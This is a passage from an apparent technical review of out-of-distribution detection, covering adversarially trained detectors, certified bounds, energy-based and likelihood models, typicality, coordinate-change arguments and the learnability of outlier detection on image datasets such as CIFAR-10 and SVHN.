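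Yin and colleagues explain the failure with the manifold hypothesis. On this view, real images occupy a thin, curved surface within the space of all pixel combinations, and they lie close together measured along that surface. Noise fills the whole space, so a search that starts from noise has to move much further to reach the data and would need many more steps.

A rough calculation indicates that the search never came near the data. Uniform noise between 0 and 1 has a variance of 1/12 per value. If the values in photographs have a standard deviation of about 0.25, a noise image and a photograph, each with 3072 values, are typically √(3072 × (1/12 + 0.25²)), or about 21, apart. With a step size of 0.1, which Yin and colleagues used elsewhere on CIFAR-10, 15 steps cover at most 1.5. The experiment therefore does not refute Proposition 1, which assumes an adversary that can reach every input.

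The same calculation casts doubt on the rest of the explanation. Two unrelated photographs are typically about 20 apart (√(3072 × 2 × 0.25²)), which is almost as far. A path along a curved surface cannot be shorter than the straight line between its ends, so the photographs are not close along the surface either. A large dataset will contain some closer pairs, but short distances are unlikely to be the main reason real auxiliary images work better.

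The results without a search (K = 0) suggest a different cause. A K = 0 model trained with Tiny Images as auxiliary data and all of CIFAR-10 as in-distribution data had an AUROC of 0.996 on unaltered SVHN images, while one trained with noise and a single class had 0.580. Travel distance cannot explain this gap, because no auxiliary images were moved in training either model. A more likely reason is that noise is too easy to reject. Neighbouring pixels usually have similar colours in a photograph but not in noise, and a network that relies only on this difference will accept out-of-distribution photographs too.

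This would also explain why 15 steps made no difference. Once D confidently separates noise from photographs, the factors in its training gradient are close to zero, so it learns little more. Starting from noise may still work in other set-ups. Yin et al. later trained a model whose search began from noise, and it generated fairly realistic CIFAR-10 images, but that result does not measure detection.

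### An attack with a radius of 100

Yin and colleagues also tested the 256-by-256-pixel models of faces, cats and churches against a much larger attack than the one with radius 7, which had barely lowered AUROC. Auto-PGD could now move each outlier a Euclidean distance of up to 100. The table compares this limit with the farthest the search could move an image during training and when generating new images. The last column gives the range over six outlier datasets.

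| Model | Farthest move in training | Farthest move in generation | AUROC at radius 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 80 | 160 | 0.041 to 0.095 |
| Cats | 50 | 112 | 0.002 to 0.013 |
| Churches | 70 | 136 | 0.030 to 0.134 |

Yin and colleagues cite these low scores as a good sign. An attack can fail because the detector is robust or because its gradients don't help the search find damaging changes, a problem known as obfuscated gradients. A working attack should always succeed if the radius is large enough. This one did, which suggests that the gradients were informative, but it does not prove that the attack at radius 7 found the most damaging changes.

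The same scores show that the models are far from the ideal solution. Under that solution, an attacker could at best make outliers tie with real data, so AUROC could not fall below 0.5. For the cat model, altered outliers scored higher than real cats in about 99% of pairs or more. These models must therefore assign many inputs scores well above those of their own data.

Part of the reason may be that the attack could move images further than training did. The cat model, which had the shortest reach in training, has the lowest scores, and the limited-reach version of the game allows high values of D outside the region that the adversary can reach. But distance may not be the whole explanation, because the auxiliary images came from ImageNet, and a point 100 away from one test outlier could still have been within reach of some training image. The attack was also more thorough than the training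 search, with 100 steps and five restarts compared with at most 40 steps. Yin and colleagues report no radius between 7 and 100, so it is unclear where detection starts to fail.

A change this large can also make an outlier resemble the data. A distance of 100, spread evenly over the image, changes each pixel value by about 0.23 on a scale from 0 to 1. The face model moves ImageNet photographs a distance of up to 160 when it turns them into faces, so some attacked images may already look partly like faces. That could justify scores as high as those of real faces, which would give an AUROC near 0.5, but not scores that are consistently higher.

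### Searches that stop too early

A model can assign high values to inputs far from the data even when its contrastive samples match the data. Suppose the inputs are points on a line, all the data are at 5, and all the auxiliary samples start at 0. The search takes ten steps of length 0.5, and the discriminator's logit is f(x) = x − 5. Every sample then stops at 5, where the discriminator's output D is 1/2. The real data raise the logit there as much as the contrastive samples lower it, so training ends even though f keeps increasing beyond 5.

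But f keeps rising beyond the data. An outlier at 8 has a logit of 3, so D is 0.953 and the outlier looks more familiar than any real input. A perfect adversary would have gone past 5 and forced D to be lower there, but the actual search stopped at 5, only because it had used up its ten steps.

Generated images show signs of the same problem. For faces, 20 steps of length 8 gave the best FID. When Yin and colleagues took more steps, up to 50 for faces and 100 for cats, the images became saturated. At the ideal solution, D is highest on the data, so once a sample reached a realistic face, more steps could not increase D.

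The total distance the search covers matters more than the number of steps. On faces, 40 steps of length 4, 20 of length 8 and 10 of length 16 all add up to 160, and they gave FIDs of 19.19, 18.97 and 19.19. Good images therefore depend on stopping the search at about the right distance.

Yin and colleagues conclude that the model has no valid steady state. A sampler's steady state is the distribution its samples settle into if it runs indefinitely. For exact Langevin sampling, this is the model's own density, exp(−E(x))/Z. Yin and colleagues note that many energy-based models trained with short sampling runs have the same problem. *Joint Classification and Generation on Tabular Data* (2026) describes JEM, for example, as taking about 20 Langevin steps per update, though JEM stores samples in a replay buffer so that later runs can continue from them.

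The example on the line also applies to maximum-likelihood training if the sampler takes the same ten steps without noise. The samples match the data, so the likelihood gradient is zero. But the energy, 5 − x, decreases without bound as x increases, so Z is infinite and the energy does not define a probability density. The result that energy equals negative log-density, up to a constant, assumes that the sampler converges. After short runs, a low energy may only mean that an input lies further along the sampler's path.

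A detector can still be useful on ordinary outliers, which may seldom lie in those directions, but an attacker who follows the gradient will move inputs directly along them.

### A detector trained for a smaller game

Proposition 1 assumes that the adversary can move an outlier any distance. When Yin and colleagues trained their image-generating CIFAR-10 model, the adversary could move an outlier a distance of at most 2.5, in 25 steps of 0.1. For their separate CIFAR-10 detector, the limit was 0.5. Unrelated photographs the size of CIFAR-10 images are typically about 20 apart, so there was probably almost no real data within these distances of the auxiliary images.

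For such a model, the limited-reach analysis predicts an AUROC of 1 even under attack. The measured scores on attacked photographs and house numbers are only between 0.70 and 0.82, plausibly because the network has to generalise to outliers it has never seen, which neither analysis covers. The scores are good evidence that adversarial training helps within small distances, but they do not test Proposition 1.

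The image-generating models match the theorem's assumptions more closely because their search had no projection. But Yin and colleagues cropped, flipped and attacked the real images during training to reduce overfitting, and they added an R1 penalty with weights from 0.01 to 100. The payoff in Proposition 1 includes neither change.

### Proofs that cover small changes

Researchers can prove a guarantee about a particular trained network for small distances. *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data* (Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein, 2020) proves one for the classifier GOOD that covers changes of up to a fixed amount to each pixel value.

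Interval bound propagation replaces each input value with a range and carries the ranges through the network. Suppose one input lies between 0.4 and 0.6, another lies between 0.1 and 0.3, and a unit computes twice the first minus the second. Its output must lie between 2 × 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.5 and 2 × 0.6 − 0.1 = 1.1. Repeating this layer by layer gives an upper limit on the classifier's confidence that holds for every allowed change to the input, without running an attack.

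Scoring each outlier at this upper limit gives a lower bound on the true worst-case AUROC. PGD gives an upper bound, so the true value lies between the two.

The ranges are often wider than necessary. If two units both compute the value above, their difference is always 0, but subtracting one range from the other gives −0.6 to 0.6. This slack can grow with every layer, which may be why deep networks are hard to train this way. The reviewers for NeurIPS 2020, where Bitterwolf and colleagues published the paper, asked them to state clearly that they could not train deeper models. They report, however, that their guarantees reduce classification accuracy only slightly, whereas certified robustness for ordinary classification usually reduces it a lot.

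The guarantee applies to each outlier separately. The upper limit can be low for one outlier and high for the next, so low limits on one dataset do not ensure low limits on another. The guarantee also does not cover altered in-distribution images, which a follow-up, *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-distribution Data (Almost) For Free*, leaves out on purpose. According to that paper, some changes to a real image resemble ordinary camera noise, while others are so unusual that a detector should arguably flag the result.

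### A theorem that assumes an energy gap

Other theorems place no limit on how an outlier may differ from the data, but their assumptions already contain much of the conclusion. Wu, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Energy-Based Model for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, fine-tune a classifier to give higher energy to transformed training images, such as rotated or blurred ones. They expect these images to lie between the data and real outliers and so form an energy barrier.

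Their Theorem 1 concerns a random in-distribution input x, an outlier x′ and a transformed image x⁺, all represented by their features. The classifier's last layer computes each logit as the product of the features with a class vector, and no class vector is longer than B. The theorem assumes that, with probability 1 − α, some x⁺ satisfies

E(x⁺) − E(x) > B‖x′ − x⁺‖ + γ,

where γ is zero or positive. It concludes that E(x′) − E(x) > γ with the same probability. For that outlier, AUROC is then at least 1 − α.

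The energy's gradient with respect to the features is the negative of a weighted average of the class vectors, so its length is at most B. Moving from x⁺ to x′ can therefore lower the energy by at most B‖x′ − x⁺‖. By assumption, the energy at x⁺ exceeds the energy at x by more than B‖x′ − x⁺‖ + γ, so the energy at x′ exceeds the energy at x by more than γ.

The assumption is strong. The same limit on the gradient means that E(x⁺) − E(x) can be at most B‖x⁺ − x‖, so the assumption can hold only if x⁺ is closer to the outlier than to x. Fine-tuning can raise the energy of transformed images, but it uses no real outliers, so it cannot ensure that a transformed image lies near each outlier. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption may not hold for a trained classifier and present the theorem as motivation for their method.

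Fine-tuning a ResNet-18 with the method raised the energy score's average AUROC over six outlier datasets from 0.900 to 0.963 with CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution data, and from 0.802 to 0.880 with CIFAR-100. But it made detection worse when CIFAR-100 was the in-distribution data and CIFAR-10 was the outlier data.

| Network | AUROC, before → after | FPR95, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 0.791 → 0.752 | 59.2% → 69.9% |
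| ResNet-34 | 0.794 → 0.895 | 82.4% → 57.5% |
| ResNet-50 | 0.823 → 0.946 | 91.4% → 33.4% |

Wu and colleagues think the drop for ResNet-18 occurs because their assumption fails. The two datasets look alike, so transformed CIFAR-100 images may overlap with CIFAR-10 images. They suggest that deeper networks avoid this because their features cluster more tightly. But they do not measure the energy barrier for the three networks. The deeper networks also had much worse FPR95 than ResNet-18 before fine-tuning, despite slightly better AUROC, so depth may not be the only relevant difference.

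### Robust detectors since 2025

Some recent work aims for robustness without a proof. Keenan, Erfani and Leckie (2025), in *HALO*, observe that earlier robust detectors often resisted attacks only on outliers or lost performance on unaltered images. They address both problems with a new form of adversarial training. Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio (2026), in *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing*, instead modify the score of an existing classifier. Their detector, ROSS, scores many copies of an input, each with random noise added, then computes the median score m and the median absolute deviation σ, a measure of how much the scores vary.

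The final score is

min(t, m) + max(0, m − t) · (1 + λ/σ),

where t is a threshold that 95% of in-distribution inputs exceed and λ sets the size of the bonus for stability. With t = 5 and λ = 1, an input with a median of 8 scores 14 if σ is 0.5 but only 9 if σ is 3. An input with a median below 5 keeps its median as its score. The method relies on the observation that outliers' scores tend to vary more under noise.

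Stoica and colleagues report improvements of up to 40 AUROC points over earlier methods under attack, and describe the protection as empirical resistance. They argue that ROSS is hard to attack because computing its score involves no gradients. Avoiding gradients in the score is weak protection on its own, since an attacker can still average the classifier's gradients over many noisy copies.

Smoothing with Gaussian noise can also give a provable bound on the median score. If an attacker moves the input by no more than the noise's standard deviation, the new median cannot exceed the 84th percentile of the original noisy scores. But ROSS works best when outliers' scores vary widely under noise, which pushes the 84th percentile far above the median and would therefore weaken the guarantee.

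A certificate can also hold while the detector stops working. *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) studies detectors that learn during use from inputs they have already judged. Its detector, WARDEN, has a proven limit on false alarms (in-distribution inputs wrongly flagged). In a stress test, an attacker moved the features of every outlier towards those of the nearest in-distribution example.

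Without an attack, WARDEN caught 61.5% of outliers and wrongly flagged 5.8% of in-distribution inputs. When the attacker moved each outlier a quarter of the way, WARDEN caught 21.6%, and at three quarters it caught 0.4%. False alarms fell to 4.5%, so the certificate held throughout. The attack changed features directly, and a real attacker might not find images that produce those features. But the certificate places no limit on missed outliers, so a detector that flagged nothing would also satisfy the limit on false alarms.

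## Would a perfectly learned density or support be enough?

False peaks that survive training and searches that are too short are failures of training. If they were gone and every model reached its exact solution, maximum-likelihood training would give the density of the data, binary adversarial training without a distance limit would give at best the support of the data, and training against unaltered outliers would give a ratio of two densities. None of these is certain to identify outliers, and most research into the reasons concerns density.

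### House numbers under a likelihood model

In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018), Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues trained Glow on CIFAR-10 and measured bits per dimension, which is −log₂ p(x) divided by the 3,072 values in an image. Fewer bits mean a higher likelihood. CIFAR-10 test images averaged 3.464 bits per dimension, and SVHN images of house numbers averaged 2.389. Over a whole image, that is 10,641 bits against 7,339, so the average house number is about 2^3,302 times as likely under the model as the average CIFAR-10 photograph.

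The same thing happened when they trained on pictures of clothing and tested on handwritten digits (2.958 bits against 1.833). Two other kinds of generative model, PixelCNN and a variational autoencoder, also assigned higher likelihood to the house numbers. Averaging five Glow models did not help, and the gap was present throughout training, so stopping early would not have prevented it. When Glow was trained on house numbers instead, it did not assign higher likelihood to CIFAR-10.

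Nalisnick and colleagues offer a partial explanation. If two datasets have the same mean and the model's log-density curves downwards around it, the dataset with the smaller variance gets the higher average likelihood. SVHN and CIFAR-10 have similar means, but SVHN's variance is 80%, 89% and 79% of CIFAR-10's in the three colour channels. For a simplified Glow, this approximation predicts the wrong order, with SVHN above CIFAR-10, whatever parameter values training produces. It also correctly predicts that greying an image raises its likelihood.

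More generally, simpler images seem to get higher likelihoods. Images of a single constant colour had the highest likelihood, at 0.589 bits per dimension. *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models* (2019) reports a clear negative correlation between an image's complexity and its likelihood. Correcting the likelihood for complexity made it competitive with the best detectors of the time.

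### Typicality in 3,072 dimensions

These models give house numbers high likelihoods but never generate anything resembling one. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) pointed out that both can be true of the same distribution. Samples come from its typical set, the inputs for which −log p(x) is close to its average, and in high dimensions this set can lie far from the peak of the density.

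In a Gaussian with 3,072 independent values, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the point of highest density is far from nearly every sample. Up to a constant, the energy is half the squared distance from the centre. Each squared value averages 1, so the squared distance averages 3,072, and nearly every sample lies close to √3,072, or 55.4, from the centre. Its energy is about 1,536, give or take 39. The centre has an energy of 0 and a density about 10^667 times higher, but the volume around it is so small that samples almost never land there.

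The table compares two detectors that use this exact density. One flags inputs with unusually high energy, and the other flags inputs whose energy is more than 78 (two standard deviations) above or below 1,536.

| Input | Distance from centre | Energy | Flag high energy only | Flag atypical energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The centre | 0 | 0 | Accepts | Flags |
| Typical sample with standard deviation 0.9 | 49.9 | 1,244 | Accepts | Flags |
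| Typical in-distribution sample | 55.4 | 1,536 | Accepts | Accepts |
| Typical sample with standard deviation 1.1 | 61.0 | 1,859 | Flags | Flags |

The outliers in the second row have 81% of the data's variance, much as SVHN has lower variance than CIFAR-10. They almost always have higher density than the data, so using density to detect them gives an AUROC of practically 0, even though the density is perfect.

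Nalisnick and colleagues propose a test that compares the average of −log p(x) over one or more test images with its average over the training images. They set the threshold by repeatedly sampling from a validation set. They report that the test worked on several of the hard dataset pairs, but that results for the same pair varied drastically between generative models.

A typicality test can also miss outliers. Suppose the outliers have the same distribution of distances from the centre as the data but all lie in one direction, like a single picture at slightly different contrasts. Their energies then have the same distribution as the data's, so any score computed from the energy has an AUROC of 0.5. *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* (Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath, 2021) proves more generally that, unless a score distinguishes practically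 every input from every other, some outlier distribution produces the same distribution of scores as the data, and detection is no better than chance.

Typical sets are also hard to define for images. *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (2020) notes that the Gaussian argument relies on samples concentrating in a thin shell, which mathematicians have proved only for restricted families of distributions.

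### A change of coordinates

Both tests assume that the value of the density at a point is meaningful. Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, dispute this. If an invertible function f re-describes every input, the density in the new coordinates is

p_new(f(x)) = p(x) / |det J(x)|,

where J is the Jacobian of f and its determinant measures how much f stretches volume around x. Stretching a region spreads its probability over more space and so lowers the density there.

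The earlier data on a line have density 0.99 between 0 and 1 and 0.01 between 3 and 4. Suppose we multiply every coordinate between 0 and 1 by 1,000 and add 999 to every coordinate above 1. The data points are the same, and each group keeps its probability, but the density of the common data falls to 0.00099 while that of the rare data stays at 0.01. The common data now have an energy of about 6.9 and the rare data about 4.6, so the rare data look more familiar.

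Le Lan and Dinh prove that, for a density that is positive everywhere on a convex space, a suitable change of coordinates f can produce almost any ranking of points by density. Another choice of f makes the data uniform, so density and typicality tests can no longer distinguish between points. The problem remains even if the distribution in the new coordinates is fixed, for example as a standard Gaussian, because in two or more dimensions, for any two points, some f swaps their densities without changing the overall distribution.

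Le Lan and Dinh argue that pixels are also an arbitrary choice of representation, even though nobody designs pixel values to mislead a detector. In their example, nearly all pixels are shades of black spread over 1,000 units of colour space, about one in 1,000 is white, and one in 10,000 is a particular dark grey. The white pixels occupy a single unit, so they have the same density as the black ones. A density test therefore flags the dark grey pixels, which look almost black, and accepts the white ones.

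The argument applies to energies that represent −log p(x), including those trained with an entropy term, because entropy also depends on the coordinates. It does not apply to an exact support, because stretching a region with zero density leaves its density at zero, or to a ratio of two densities, because both are divided by the same determinant. It also can't fully explain the observed failures. PixelCNN also gave higher probabilities to house numbers, even though it models discrete images, whose probabilities do not change when they are relabelled.

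### The case for model error

Zhang and colleagues argue more simply that the models are wrong. Nobody would expect to draw a house number from the CIFAR-10 distribution, even with infinitely many samples. If the true density of house numbers is zero, a perfect model assigns them all lower density than the data, and no change of coordinates alters this. They also show that a model can generate good images and have a high likelihood on held-out data but still fail at detection.

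The error could be tiny, judging by the published Glow figures. A Glow trained on SVHN needs 2.057 bits per dimension for SVHN images, or 6,319 bits per image. Suppose an otherwise perfect CIFAR-10 model drew each image from that SVHN model with probability m. It would then need at most 6,319 + log₂(1/m) bits for an SVHN image. An m of 2 to the power of −1,020, or about 10^−307, is enough to reach the 7,339 bits observed. Such a model would never generate an SVHN image in practice, and its likelihood on CIFAR-10 would be unchanged to hundreds of decimal places.

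Model error can also come from using the wrong kind of model. *Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection with Batch Normalization* (2019) fits a bell curve to one-dimensional data for which 0 is a highly atypical value, yet the best fit peaks at 0. This would happen with data in two narrow clusters around −1 and 1.

Le Lan and Dinh question the claim that the supports do not overlap, because adding even the slightest Gaussian noise to the images makes the density positive everywhere. But slight noise alone would not reverse the ranking. If the noise had a standard deviation of 0.01 per value, a house number's distance of 10 from the nearest clean CIFAR-10 image would add about 500,000 to its energy, while the noise in an ordinary CIFAR-10 image would add about 1,536.

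If there were a 10^−307 chance of a house number appearing among the photographs, even the true density would rank house numbers above most photographs. No dataset could distinguish that probability from zero, so measurement can't settle the dispute over whether the house numbers in SVHN lie inside the support. In practice, a density score is reliable only if the model is correct about events too rare to observe. *The Signal in the Noise* (2026) still lists typicality and estimation error among the proposed explanations, as well as the view that low-level features shared by all images dominate the likelihood.

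### What a perfect support leaves out

A perfect support detector gives every input inside the support the same score, so it cannot detect outliers there. Suppose a camera freezes and keeps sending the same ordinary street scene. The frames no longer follow the data distribution, but each one lies in the support, so a detector that examines one frame at a time accepts them all.

Density ranks inputs inside the support, but the ranking helps only with some outliers. Zhang and colleagues prove that when the supports overlap, no detector can be perfect and a wrong density can do better than the true one. The earlier example illustrates this. Inputs A, B and C have probabilities 0.7, 0.3 and 0 under the data distribution, and the table gives AUROC for three detectors.

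| Outlier probabilities at A, B, C | True density | Support | Wrong density, B ranked above A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.1, 0 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 0.1, 0.9, 0 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

In the first row, outliers occur mostly where the data are densest, so the true density does worse than chance. The best possible ranking uses the data probability divided by the outlier probability, which is 0.78 at A and 3 at B, but this requires knowing the outliers in advance. The support detector scores 0.5 unless some outliers lie at C, and it never scores lower.

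The table also does not show the difficulty of estimating support from a finite training set. The training points are isolated, and a detector has to widen them into a region. Suppose the training points on the line are 0.1, 0.4, 0.5, 0.9 and 3.2, and the detector accepts anything within a radius r of one of them. With r = 0.1, it flags a new in-distribution point at 0.7. With r = 0.25, it accepts 0.7 but flags 3.9, which is also in-distribution. With r = 0.75, it accepts 3.9, but also 1.5 and 2.6, which are outliers. Rare data need a wide radius because they have few training points, but a wide radius lets in outliers.

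There may be no radius that works in pixel space. By the earlier estimate, unrelated photographs the size of CIFAR-10 images are typically about 20 apart, and a photograph is typically about 21 from uniform noise. A radius large enough to connect unrelated photographs would therefore come close to accepting noise. A neural network has no explicit radius, and how far the region it accepts extends beyond the training data depends on its architecture, on the cropping and flipping of training images, and on how far PGD moves the contrastive samples.

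### A ratio to the auxiliary data

With no search steps (K = 0), binary adversarial training compares the data with unaltered outliers from the auxiliary distribution p0. The earlier formula for fixed noise then applies, with p0 as the noise:

D(x) = p_data(x) / (p_data(x) + p0(x)).

If the outliers outnumber the data by a factor λ, p0 in the denominator of D becomes λp0. The ranking stays the same, because D still rises with p_data/p0.

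The ranking depends on p0. In the example on the line, auxiliary data spread evenly from 0 to 10 give D = 0.91 on the common data, 0.09 on the rare data and 0 elsewhere. If 90% of the auxiliary data instead lie between 0 and 1 and the rest between 5 and 10, D is 0.52 on the common data and 1 on the rare data. It is undetermined at 2, where neither in-distribution nor auxiliary samples occur. When PGD moves the outliers, their distribution after the search replaces p0.

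*Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* shows that several methods estimate this same ratio. One is the fine-tuning method of Liu and colleagues, whose best energy, as noted earlier, is linear in the probability π that an input comes from the data. The method uses squared penalties to pull the energy towards a low target m_in on data and a high target m_out on outliers, which gives

E(x) = π·m_in + (1 − π)·m_out.

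With targets of −20 and −5, an input that comes from the data with probability 0.75 has energy −16.25. Adding an outlier class to a classifier and scoring inputs by that class gives the same ranking. Outlier Exposure differs because its optimal score combines π with the classifier's confidence.

A density is also a ratio of this kind, with uniform noise as the auxiliary data. As one would therefore expect, density models are of little use for detecting photographs of unfamiliar objects, just as the discriminator that Yin and colleagues trained against noise was barely better than chance on real images. Densities also depend on the choice of coordinates, because noise that is uniform in one set of coordinates is not uniform in another.

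*Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* used CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution data and took the auxiliary outliers from Open Images. The table gives FPR95, and the average is over seven test sets, not including Open Images.

| Method | Average | SVHN | CIFAR-100 | Open Images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier, confidence | 53.0% | 47.9% | 60.4% | 63.7% |
| Energy fine-tuning | 18.6% | 10.4% | 65.6% | 1.4% |
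| Extra class for outliers | 18.8% | 2.4% | 72.0% | 0.1% |
| Discriminator sharing a network with a classifier | 19.6% | 4.7% | 77.5% | 0.0% |
| Outlier Exposure | 15.2% | 9.6% | 54.1% | 3.5% |

The three methods that estimate the ratio have almost the same average. All three are nearly perfect on Open Images but miss more CIFAR-100 images than the ordinary classifier, which was trained without outliers. CIFAR-100 images plausibly look more like CIFAR-10 than like Open Images, so the ratio is high for them. The choice of auxiliary data thus determines which images count as unfamiliar, and a more accurate ratio would not correct a poor choice. Outlier Exposure did better on CIFAR-100, probably because its score also uses what the classifier learned about the ten classes.

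Le Lan and Dinh see the explicit choice of a background distribution as an advantage, because using a density alone makes the same choice implicitly. Zhang and Wischik, in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*, likewise argue that the likelihood ratio is a principled method, not just a fix for density.

### Does generative training help detection?

If density itself were the right score, training a model to represent the data better should improve detection. Elflein, Charpentier and colleagues tested this in *On Out-of-distribution Detection with Energy-based Models* (2021) by training energy-based models with Langevin samples, VERA's generator, or score matching, which needs no contrastive samples. The baselines were a normalizing flow (an exact-likelihood model such as Glow) and the energy of an ordinary classifier.

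The table shows the area under the precision–recall curve for four of the ten main tests, with in-distribution as the positive class. Segment and Sensorless are tabular datasets of measurements, and Elflein and colleagues held out some of their classes as outliers. The ± values show the spread between training runs.

| Model | CIFAR-10 against SVHN | Clothing against letters | Segment | Sensorless |
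|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier energy | 0.475 ± 0.046 | 0.509 ± 0.067 | 0.334 ± 0.018 | 0.330 ± 0.013 |
| Normalizing flow | 0.316 | 0.937 | 0.995 ± 0.002 | 0.944 |
| Langevin | 0.607 ± 0.246 | 0.769 ± 0.027 | 0.982 ± 0.022 | 0.728 ± 0.162 |
| Score matching | 0.458 ± 0.072 | 0.573 ± 0.137 | 0.794 ± 0.243 | 0.671 ± 0.203 |
| VERA | 0.373 ± 0.047 | 0.762 ± 0.221 | 0.946 ± 0.072 | 0.457 ± 0.106 |

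Across all tests, including those with artificial outliers such as noise, the energy-based models beat the classifier energy by an average of 36% to 63%, depending on the training method. Compared with the flow, they did 12% better on average with Langevin training, 4% better with VERA and 4% worse with score matching. Generative training helped compared with a classifier that never modelled its inputs, but the energy-based models had no consistent advantage over the flow.

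Elflein and colleagues suspected that the models were learning low-level features instead of content, and tried three remedies. Adding class labels to the training improved detection of natural outliers by 30% on average. On CIFAR-10, however, labels worsened detection of natural outliers for Langevin training and VERA, and they lowered performance on artificial outliers by 12%. Training on a classifier's features instead of pixels improved detection by 54% on natural outliers and 11% on artificial ones. Narrow layers that force the network to compress its features also improved detection of natural outliers with every training method. All three remedies change which features the model uses without making it a more accurate model of pixels.

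Later results also show that a model can fit the data worse yet detect better. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) starts with a Gaussian fitted to in-distribution data and gradually replaces its covariance with a trivial one. At each step, the fit gets worse but detection improves. The paper also reports that a Diffusion Transformer, a modern image generator, can fail catastrophically as a detector. In *OOD Detection with immature Models* (2025), partly trained Glow models matched and mostly outperformed fully trained ones at detection. Their score came from the gradients in each layer, so this result is not direct evidence about likelihood.

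In *Learning Through Energy Refinement and Manifold Projection*, Zemouri (2026) trained an energy-based model together with an autoencoder on handwritten digits, alternating Langevin steps with passes through the autoencoder to produce contrastive samples. Over 13 training runs, Zemouri compared several rules for choosing a checkpoint. Choosing the checkpoint with the lowest FID on generated digits gave FIDs of 2,834 to 4,589. Choosing the one with the largest energy gap between real digits and stored samples gave FIDs of 8,790 to 20,593, and some of those checkpoints generated only a few kinds of digit. These FIDs were measured with a digit classifier, so they are not comparable with FIDs elsewhere.

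Zemouri reports best AUROCs of 0.965 to 0.984. These figures are optimistic because they are the best scores seen during training, and the paper does not name the outlier dataset. Zemouri states that the best checkpoints for detection were not consistently the best for generation, but gives no table comparing the two. The evidence is limited and comes from one simple dataset, but it agrees with Kong and Ramanan's experience that a GAN's training error was a poor guide to which discriminator to keep.

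### What can be learned at all

Fang (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, uses the theory of probably approximately correct (PAC) learning to study whether any algorithm could learn to detect outliers, regardless of its score. Roughly, a task is learnable if some algorithm, given enough training data, comes as close as desired to the best achievable error with high probability. Fang derives a condition that every learnable detection problem must meet, and uses it to prove that detection is impossible to learn in several settings. Some of the assumptions behind these results may not hold in practice, and for some practical settings Fang gives necessary and sufficient conditions for learnability.

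Overlap between data and outliers is one obstacle. Suppose an input has probability 0.3 under the data and 0.9 under the outliers. If 10% of test inputs are outliers, the input is three times as likely to be data (0.27 against 0.09), so the detector should accept it. If half are outliers, it is three times as likely to be an outlier (0.45 against 0.15), so the detector should flag it. The detector cannot learn which case applies from in-distribution training data.

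Separate supports are not always enough either, according to *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025). The paper distinguishes uniform learnability, where one sample size works for every problem in a class, from non-uniform learnability, where the required size may depend on the problem.

Suppose the data lie evenly between 0 and 1, every outlier is at least a distance g from that interval, and the detector accepts anything closer than g to one of 100 training points. It never accepts an outlier. It flags well under 1% of new in-distribution points when g = 0.05, but about 90% when g = 0.0005, because most of them then have no training point that close. No sample size works for every g, so detection is not uniformly learnable here. For any fixed g, a large enough sample works, even if g is unknown, provided the radius shrinks slowly as the sample grows.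 Images vary in many directions at once, and the number of samples needed to cover the support this way grows exponentially with the number of directions.
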